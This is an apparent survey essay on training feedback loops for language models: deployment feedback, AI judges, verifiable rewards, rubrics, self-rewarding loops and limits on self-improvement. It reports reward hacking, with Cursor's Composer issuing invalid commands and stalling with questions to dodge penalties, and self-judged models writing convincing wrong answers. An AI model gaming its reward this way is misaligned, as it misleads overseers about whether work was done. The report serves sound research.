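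*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) reports that training a chatbot on signals of longer conversations tended to make it more controversial or unfriendly. Training on whether the user replied had the worst effect, possibly because people find provocative messages hard to ignore. A signal that combined length with signs of joy cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

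The feedback loop between users and a chatbot depends on engagement, because people who use the chatbot more leave more feedback. The claim that more feedback could cause a sudden jump is about capability, but a strong loop could make a product steadily harder to stop using without making it much better at anything else.

### Feedback loops at work

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop at NVIDIA, where an internal assistant answers employees' questions about topics like holidays, benefits and company policy. More than 30,000 staff had access to it, but only about 800 used it in a typical week. Over three months, users gave 1,224 ratings, 495 of them negative. They asked about 2,000 questions a week, which works out to about one rating for every 21 questions. That rate is similar to the one in a large dataset of ChatGPT conversations, 4%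 of which contained feedback.

Diagnosing the failures took much more work than collecting the ratings. The assistant passes each question to one of seven specialized components, and 26 of the 495 complaints arose because it chose the wrong one. For example, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays. About another 3% arose because the assistant reworded the question badly before searching. NVIDIA fixed these two problems, which left more than 90% of the complaints unaddressed.

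The main benefit was speed. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters chose the right component 96% of the time, matching the 70-billion-parameter model it replaced, and took less than a third as long. Rewording improved from 73.8% to 77.5%, but NVIDIA measured this on synthetic questions that a larger model had generated from four real mistakes. Shukla and colleagues describe one round of fixes and don't report whether better answers led to more use or more ratings.

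Airbnb got richer feedback by asking its customer support staff. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model drafts two replies to a customer. The support worker picks the better one, explains whether they will use it, rates the documents it is based on and adds anything missing. Forty workers did this for more than 5,000 cases. The system cut the time needed to update the models from three months to weeks.

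Workers handling real cases also gave more reliable judgements. Reviewers found a worker's preference consistent with the reply sent in 83% of cases, compared with 64% for annotations made separately from the live work. Training on the separate annotations raised a helpfulness score from 0.658 to 0.691, and training on the live feedback raised it further to 0.713, so the live loop accounted for only about 40% of the total gain.

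The benefit also shrank as models got better. The same feedback raised the helpfulness of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.38 to 0.61, but raised that of a newer 70-billion-parameter Llama model only from 0.63 to 0.64. This is evidence against a loop that strengthens as the model improves. Airbnb also pays the people who give the feedback, so satisfying customers doesn't automatically produce more of it.

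### Updating a model every few hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a much more direct loop. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that the model handled over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release an update and collect the data for the next one.

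The training method rewards the model for knowing when to stay silent. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), but programmers had to ignore at least 21% fewer bad ones. This is an improvement, though a smaller one than the 28% rise might suggest. GitHub's *The road to better completions* also reports that focusing heavily on acceptance rate for its coding assistant, Copilot, could favour short, simple suggestions. Cursor's full reward also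 takes the size of a suggestion into account.

By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases it. In a controlled test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by about 10%.

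Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward each time. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulated test, where it just raises the score. Even so, Cursor had to notice the problem, and a fast loop gives a company less time to do so.

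### Training on feedback in old chat logs

Developers can also train on conversations that users have already had. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the fact that a model can often fix its answer once it has seen the user's complaint. Their method computes how likely the model is to write each token of the original answer, first without the user's next message and then with it. The training signal for token i is

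$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message, y_i is the token, and y_{<i} is the part of the answer before it. A negative value makes the token less likely in future. Suppose a user asks for a yes or a no, gets a full sentence, and complains. With the complaint in view, the model gives a lower probability to the extra words, so training discourages them. If the user simply changes the subject, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing.

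They trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on 14,000 conversations from a collection selected for signs of feedback.

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general quality) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (hard prompts) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
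| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The selected conversations improved every test score, though only by one to three points. They made up roughly 3% of the full collection, so most conversations contribute little. The random sample gave smaller gains and slightly lowered two scores. A smaller Qwen model gained eight points on AlpacaEval but got worse on hard prompts.

Liu and colleagues found earlier that using the content of users' feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Part of the difficulty is deciding how widely a complaint applies. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message may call for several changes, each suited to different tasks, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

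These experiments trained models only once, on fixed logs, and older OpenAI models had written the answers in the conversations that Kleine Buening and colleagues used. Nobody then released an improved model to see whether it attracted better feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues did test repeated learning with simulated users, but in that test a model adapted to one user's style preferences within about 50 exchanges. That kind of adaptation would add little to the user loop.

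### When users are polite or can't see the result

Small errors in judging feedback can build up over many rounds. Kongsilp tested this by having a small model do 30 tasks a day, then training it each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The main task was shopping in a simulated online store for an item that met a request. Scores started at about 13 out of 100, and the table shows the averages after 14 days.

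| Who chose the attempts to learn from | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's comments | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

When the model judged its own work, it reached 55 by day 7 and then lost most of the gain. Adding the user's comments didn't prevent this. In five runs that lasted a year, the average peaked at 52 in the first week and ended at 5.

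Kongsilp then made the simulated users more realistic, so that some thanked the model politely after it had failed. A separate model used their reactions to classify which attempts had succeeded. In three of five runs, it misclassified one to three polite goodbyes as successes on the first night, and the scores fell almost to zero and never recovered. A more cautious version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this version, four of five runs stayed near the best possible result for two weeks, but their scores then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. By then the model was learning from only about two attempts a day, though Kongsilp doesn't know whether that caused the decline.

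Reading feedback carefully doesn't help when the user is mistaken. In a simulated customer service task, customers couldn't see whether the model had really changed their booking or order. They often thanked it sincerely for work it hadn't done, and 80% of the attempts accepted for training were failures. After training on these attempts, the larger of the two models tested completed 4% of tasks, down from 23%. Training only on true successes also lowered its score, to 13%, perhaps because most of the successes came from a single kind of task.

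The shopping runs contain something like a threshold, but it depended on the accuracy of the first few lessons rather than the amount of feedback. Among 20 runs that relied on users' reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or below. Of the other thirteen, twelve finished at 28 or above, and the remaining run never learned from anything. Some runs reached scores in the 50s with seven lessons or fewer.

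The rise to 63 also overstates the gain in capability. Training on true outcomes raised the share of test tasks on which the model completed a purchase from 19% to 99%, but the average quality of a purchase hardly changed, at 67 before and 63 after. The model had mainly learned to press the buy button, which is a good example of feedback bringing out an ability the model already had. All the users were simulated and the models were tiny by current standards, so the collapses may not happen as quickly in a large chatbot with millions of users. One misread thank-you would hardly matter there, although a habit of thanking the chatbot for failures still could if many users shared it.

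### How strong these loops were

None of these companies published what one would need to calculate loop strength. A developer could measure it by training one model on half of its live feedback and another on all of it, then giving each to a random group of users. If the group with the second model supplied a fraction x more usable feedback, the loop strength would be

$$g = \log_2(1 + x)$$

Getting 5% more feedback would mean a strength of 0.07, and getting twice as much would mean a strength of one. This test would miss people who joined because the chatbot had improved, so it would somewhat understate the strength.

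Meta's largest gain in depth was 19.4%. Assuming users gave feedback in proportion to their activity, this gain would imply a strength of only about 0.26 if feedback had doubled since the previous version, but close to one if feedback had grown by just 20%. Meta didn't report the growth, so a single release isn't enough to determine the strength. The whole series is more informative, and its monthly gains didn't speed up. The loop was also weak by design, because the supply of judgements depended on Meta's budget for annotators.

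Cursor's loop is closer to the one that is supposed to cause a sudden jump in capability, because users' reactions train the model directly and more use produces more reactions. But the published gains for Composer are around 2% to 3%, and Cursor doesn't say how many cycles or how much feedback produced them. Releasing a model every five hours means feedback improves the product sooner, but it doesn't by itself make the loop stronger.

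The evidence therefore favours a loop strength well below one for products like these. But it comes from a few companies that chose what to publish, and their tests measured activity or accepted code more often than general ability. The tests also can't rule out that loop strength rises temporarily as a chatbot becomes reliable enough for long tasks, because none of these products went through such a change while its developer was measuring.

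## Replacing human judges with AI judges and automatic checks

Meta's budget for paid annotators limited its feedback loop, no matter how many conversations users supplied. A developer could avoid that limit if something other than a person did the judging, but the argument for a feedback bottleneck assumes that only people can do it.

Developers now use two substitutes for human judges. One is AI feedback, in which a model judges the answers. The other is verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum has the right answer.

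### AI feedback

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without any human labels of harm. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain English. A model first answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticized each answer in light of a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. The model then produced pairs of answers, and an AI judge chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human comparisons in training the reward model, and the rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

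Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than equally helpful ones trained on human labels of harm. But the researchers still used human comparisons to train for helpfulness, and the chatbot they started from had already learned from human feedback. They wrote that their long-term goal was to make human supervision as effective as possible, not to remove it.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared human and AI feedback. They trained small models in the same way on comparisons made either by people or by a larger model, then asked people to judge the results.

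| What people judged | Fine-tuning only | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the fine-tuned model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the fine-tuned model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

AI feedback did about as well as human feedback on the first two tasks and better on the third, and the researchers estimated that it cost less than a tenth as much. Combining the two was no better than using human feedback alone.

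The judge didn't have to be larger than the model in training. In one test of helpful dialogue, a model scored answers during the training of an exact copy of itself, and people preferred the trained copy's answers to the original's 66% of the time. This is a case of self-improvement, but it was a single round starting from a small model from 2023.

AI judges have biases of their own. Lee and colleagues found that the order of two answers affected which one the judge picked, so they asked for every judgement twice, once in each order. *RankBuffer* (2026) still lists sensitivity to position and length among the weaknesses of AI judges. Collecting more judgements doesn't remove a bias that the judges share, and the same is true of human annotators.

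### Verifiable rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to reason without any human judgements of its answers. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked whether each had the right result in the required format. The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

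Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and a positive A_i makes that answer more likely in future. If right answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and four of the 16 are right, then A_i is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, their rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs questions that the model solves only some of the time.

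R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average for human contestants. Training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. At the estimated price of Llama 2's comparisons, paying people to judge that many answers would have cost about $96 million.

The number of different questions was much smaller, roughly 200,000, and each needed a known answer. People still had to supply good problems, but they didn't have to judge the attempts. DeepSeek also didn't use reward models for these tasks, because it had found that models learned to exploit them during large-scale training.

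### Rubrics for open-ended answers

Most conversation has no answer key. Lambert describes how AI feedback expanded from comparisons to rubrics, or lists of grading criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) defined the reward for an answer as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the weight of that criterion. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a particular mistake 0.9. Suppose that a rubric for a question about a child's fever has one essential criterion, two important ones and one mistake to avoid. An answer that misses one of the important criteria scores 2.6/3.3, or 0.79. A verifiable reward is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion, that the answer is correct.

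The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. The rubric-trained models in the table used a variant in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge with no rubric | 23.9% |
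| AI judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model that had seen a good answer worked about as well as rubrics written by physicians. When the model wrote rubrics without seeing such an answer, the score fell by about four points. Expert knowledge therefore still helped, but a single reference answer seems to have provided most of it. Gunjal and colleagues worked at Scale AI, which sells human expertise, so they had no obvious interest in finding that AI-written rubrics were as good. However, an AI judge also graded the test, and it could share some of the training judge's blind spots.

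Newer methods are meant to keep rubrics useful as the model improves. *EvoRS* (2026) reviews several that use the model's latest answers to generate or revise criteria during training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubrics with small programs that check firm requirements, which could include a word limit. Rubrics can also improve training in mathematics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize faulty reasoning even when the final answer is right.

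### The human work that remains

People have moved from judging individual answers to deciding how a machine should judge them. They write principles and rubrics, build tasks, and check whether the automatic judges work. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), for example, built human knowledge of the subject into a training environment for generating web applications. DeepSeek still used human annotation to create training examples for tasks with no reliable reward.

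One piece of this work can produce many judgements. A rubric can grade thousands of attempts, and R1-Zero produced an average of about 26 answers per question during training. But each piece may take much longer to make than a comparison. An engineer at Mechanize, a company that makes training environments, spends about a week building one to fix a single observed weakness, according to Reed (2026) in *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay on whether AI can improve itself in isolation. This fits the shift in laboratories' spending towards specialists.

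AI judges and automatic checks can therefore replace human feedback for most individual judgements. It is still plausible that people have to define success wherever no one has already written a definition.

### How much carries over to conversation

If training on mathematics and code also made models better at conversation, developers could avoid the shortage of human judgement even where automatic checks don't exist. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of a pretrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. They used the same training algorithm throughout but varied the prompts and the source of the reward. The sources included a reward model trained on human preferences.

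| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many fields, automatic check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions from many fields, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

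Training on mathematics alone raised AlpacaEval scores by 45% as much as chat training did, and Arena-Hard scores by 71% as much. This transfer is large, but it probably overstates what an existing chatbot would gain from the same training. The starting model had only learned to predict text, so almost any training that taught it to answer questions would have raised its scores.

Training on more automatically checked questions did not close the gap. Another model, trained on 46 times as many of these questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the model trained on mathematics. AI judges graded both conversation tests, so the chat-trained model may have learned to write answers that such judges rate highly. But correcting the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting still left a 14-point gap between the chat-trained and math-trained models.

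Transfer in the other direction was surprisingly strong. Although its training used no reference answers, the chat-trained model nearly matched the mathematics-trained one on MATH500 and on code. It scored lower on the hardest competition problems (11.7% compared with 14.3%). Human preferences evidently contain much information about correct reasoning, and a reward model can apply it to many new answers after people have provided it once.

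DeepSeek's results show a similar pattern in a much larger model. After R1-Zero, the company started again from the pretrained model and built R1 in stages.

| Model or stage | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: automatic checks only | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1, stage 1: thousands of conversational examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Stage 2: reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
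| Stage 3: fine-tuning on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Stage 4: automatic checks and preference rewards | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The second stage added 15 points on AIME but changed the conversation scores much less, raising one and lowering the other. Among the stages after the first, the last brought the largest gains in conversation, although people did not supply most of its new judgements. DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons judged by one of its own models. It used preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the model to exploit them. The Arena-Hard score should be read with some caution, because the model that judged the comparisons used that benchmark's prompt format.

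In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that transfer also depends on the model. They trained a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

The average number of strategies the Qwen model used per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. About 13% of its answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model, though more attempts might have revealed it. Training seems mostly to have changed how often the model used each strategy. This helps on a new task only if the favoured strategies suit it. For example, checking each step may improve tax advice but do little for a letter of condolence.

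Developers still train general abilities separately. According to Interconnects, GLM-5, a Chinese model from February 2026, was trained first on reasoning, then on longer tasks that require taking actions, and then on general behaviour.

### When models learn from their own judgements

In an AI-judged loop, models judge and train models without a person taking part in each round. The loop could run as fast as computing power allows, but it needs a source of information about which answers are better.

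*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a very simple version of self-rewarding training, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Training then makes likely answers even more likely. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time, repeated training pushes it towards always being right. But if the right answer has a probability of 30% and a wrong one has 40%, the same training pushes the model towards always giving that wrong answer. The training can make a model use what it knows more consistently, but it gives the model no information about which of its beliefs are false.

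A judge that reads the answers can also go wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen models on their own verdicts on answers to school mathematics problems, suppressed their step-by-step reasoning, and checked their accuracy against a hidden answer key. The models learned to write wrong answers that looked right, so the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%.

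A judge can't accept more than 100% of answers, so the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed 100% minus accuracy. At 20% accuracy, the gap could reach 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. At 95% accuracy, it could reach only 5. Self-judgement is therefore most dangerous on tasks the model has yet to learn, the tasks on which a loop would have to work to produce new capabilities. A reward that did not depend on the judge's reaction to the answer it was shown prevented the problem in Zhou's tests.

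Loops can also make progress look larger than it is. Suppose ten new versions of a system are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 70%. On a 16-question test, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of the ten scores would average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would appear about 17 points better than it is. With 256 questions, it would appear only about 4 points better.

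*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured errors of about this size when Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best. The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Most proposed changes after the first made the system worse. Larger tests made the reported gains more accurate, but they increased the real gains on only one of the two tasks. The experiment changed instructions rather than parameters, but any loop that repeatedly selects by a small test could have the same problem.

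Reliable checks keep a model from learning false lessons, but its improvement still slows. In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied loops in which a model trains on those of its answers that pass a check. As the model improves, more of its answers pass, which gives it more training data for the next round. These gains shrink as the acceptance rate approaches 100%. Going from 20% to 40% doubles the data from the same number of attempts, whereas a model that already passes 90% can get at most 11% more. Further improvement requires harder tasks, and the theory shows that moving from easy tasks to hard ones can work better than training on a fixed mixture.

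### Taking the last person out of the cycle

AI judges also suggest a different version of the jump claim, in which the threshold is the point where developers no longer have to wait for people at all. Suppose that a development cycle takes 100 days and human judgement accounts for 20 of them. Even if everything else became instantaneous, the cycle would still take 20 days, so development could be at most five times as fast. If human judgement takes a share h of the original cycle and everything else becomes s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

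$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

This is known in computing as Amdahl's law. As s grows, the speed-up approaches 1/h.

| Human share of the cycle | Everything else 10 times as fast | Everything else 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0% | 10 | 100 | None from this source |

Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang made a broader version of this argument in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023). They pointed out that if AI made writing a hundred times as fast but didn't speed up construction, the economy might only double. They applied the same reasoning to research and listed human feedback among the inputs that limit AI development. In a later exchange with a critic, they said the important step is removing the last human, and doubted that safety researchers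 would give up final judgement when the stakes were high.

The table shows why that step need not cause a jump. Removing a human share h multiplies the speed by 1 + h(s − 1), where s is the speedup of everything else. If everything else is ten times as fast, removing the last 1% makes the cycle only 9% faster. If everything else is 100 times as fast, removing it nearly doubles the speed. Developers would probably also reduce the share gradually, because each reduction helps even while people still do some of the work.

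Other delays limit the gain further. Suppose that training runs and experiments take 10% of the original cycle and can't go faster without more computers. With a human share of 5%, the upper limit is 1/0.15, or 6.7 times the original speed. Removing people raises the limit to ten times, an improvement of 50%.

The share h measures waiting time, not the amount of human work. Specialists who write rubrics for the next model while the current one is training may add nothing to the length of the cycle, so a laboratory could employ thousands of people and still have an h close to zero. A single remaining reviewer matters only if others have to wait for that person, as they would if every release needed the reviewer's approval.

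### Whether computing power takes over as the limit

Automatic judging and the training that follows both use computing power. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning turns this power into capability very inefficiently. He compared OpenAI's published charts for its first reasoning models. Giving a model 100 times as much computing power to think about each problem typically raised its score on a test such as AIME from 20% to 80%. Getting the same improvement through more reinforcement learning required about a 10,000-fold increase in the computing power used for that training.

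The early gains were cheap because developers had used so little reinforcement learning before. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, using ten times as much adds only about 9% to the total cost of training. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as high. Ord estimated that an improvement comparable to a new generation of GPT would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, and concluded that the cheap gains were nearly over.

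Later research supports the general shape of Ord's curve more than the forecast. Cheng and colleagues fitted two kinds of curve to their results, one in which performance rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power and one in which it follows an S-curve in that logarithm. Both imply that equal gains need ever larger increases in computing power. But the early part of a curve did not always predict the later part well, and its reliability depended on the training data and the subject. The slope from one mathematics test is therefore a weak basis for forecasting other abilities. Such a forecast also assumes that the method stays the same, but better algorithms, better tasks or a stronger pretrained model could bring the same gain with less computing power. AI progress in mathematics and programming remained fast in the year after Ord wrote.

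### Data better than any person can supply

In an essay on data shortages, Forethought considers what would happen if AI took over AI research and became better at it than people. It defines a "human-quality ceiling" as the level of the best training data that developers could easily get from human experts or from things people have made. Below the ceiling, developers can get better data by filtering text, recording experts or asking a model to rebuild existing software. Above it, they have to construct data that is better than anything available, which a model could do by thinking for a long time about each demonstration or by designing harder problems whose answers it can check.

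Forethought expects this to slow progress once, when AI passes the ceiling, but not to stop it from accelerating. The argument depends on the difficulty staying about the same at every later stage. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. The table compares a constant handicap with one that grows by 30% at each step.

| Step | No handicap | Every step takes 50% longer | Handicap starts at 50% longer and grows |
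|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 21.1 |

Progress still accelerates with a constant handicap, although every step takes longer than it would without one. Progress slows down with the growing handicap. If the handicap grows by 25% at each step, progress neither accelerates nor slows down, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

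A constant handicap is most plausible where answers stay easy to check. A proof-checking program works as well on a brilliant proof as on an ordinary one, although someone still has to find problems worth solving. In conversation, the handicap could well grow, because human judgement doesn't automatically improve when chatbots do. Llama 2's annotators found comparisons harder as the answers improved. AI judges could help, but people would then have to decide whether to trust them on questions that people can't assess themselves.

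Forethought acknowledges that the ceiling may matter little. Data quality has been approaching it in many areas, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made this period of rapid improvement take more than twice as long. It also expects AI to discover learning methods that need no more examples than people do. With such methods, four months of recorded work from 1,000 people in one job, over 300 years of experience in total, might be enough to teach an AI that job. Developers would still need human data, but they could collect it quickly.

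### Whether improvement can happen inside a laboratory

Reed argues that an AI improving itself against benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Reed cites evidence that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. If automatic checks are this unreliable in programming, they may be even less reliable for most other work.

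Learning from fewer examples doesn't help if no relevant examples exist. Reed argues that for many tasks the internet contains plenty of advice but few records of anyone doing them, and that some information appears only when customers react to a real product. In those cases, an AI would have to learn through use, and only as fast as the outside world responds.

Conversation is partly an exception, because text includes millions of real exchanges that a model can study, as well as advice about how to converse. But the text often omits the outcome, such as whether a user followed medical advice and got better. Reed's argument is therefore stronger for the usefulness of advice than for tone or clarity.

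Forethought and Reed disagree mainly about whether a learning method developed on easily checked tasks would work on others. Forethought points out that a network trained on chess is poor at Go, but the same learning algorithm can master both games. Reed replies that researchers need to test algorithms on real work to tell which one learns it best. Cotra and Narayanan identified a similar test in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in 2025. Narayanan, who expects the outside world to limit the pace of AI development, said that strong transfer from games to more open-ended tasks would count against that view.

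Yin and Cheng and their colleagues found partial and uneven transfer, but they measured what trained models could do on other tasks. Their experiments didn't test Forethought's claim, which is about how quickly a new learning method could pick up those tasks.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Lambert expects models to become central to their own development but thinks friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He argues that automated research works best with a single clear measure, whereas building a good general model means improving many things without damaging others. Adding AI agents also brings diminishing returns, because similar models tend to have similar ideas and people have to direct the agents. One researcher can usefully manage three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks a day.

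Lambert bases these limits on his experience rather than on measurements, and the limit on supervision will ease if models learn to plan research for other models. His remark about writing is harder to answer. He thinks models mostly stop improving at writing because people's preferences conflict, and a faster judge doesn't resolve that conflict. The chatbot has to learn from each reader what that reader wants.
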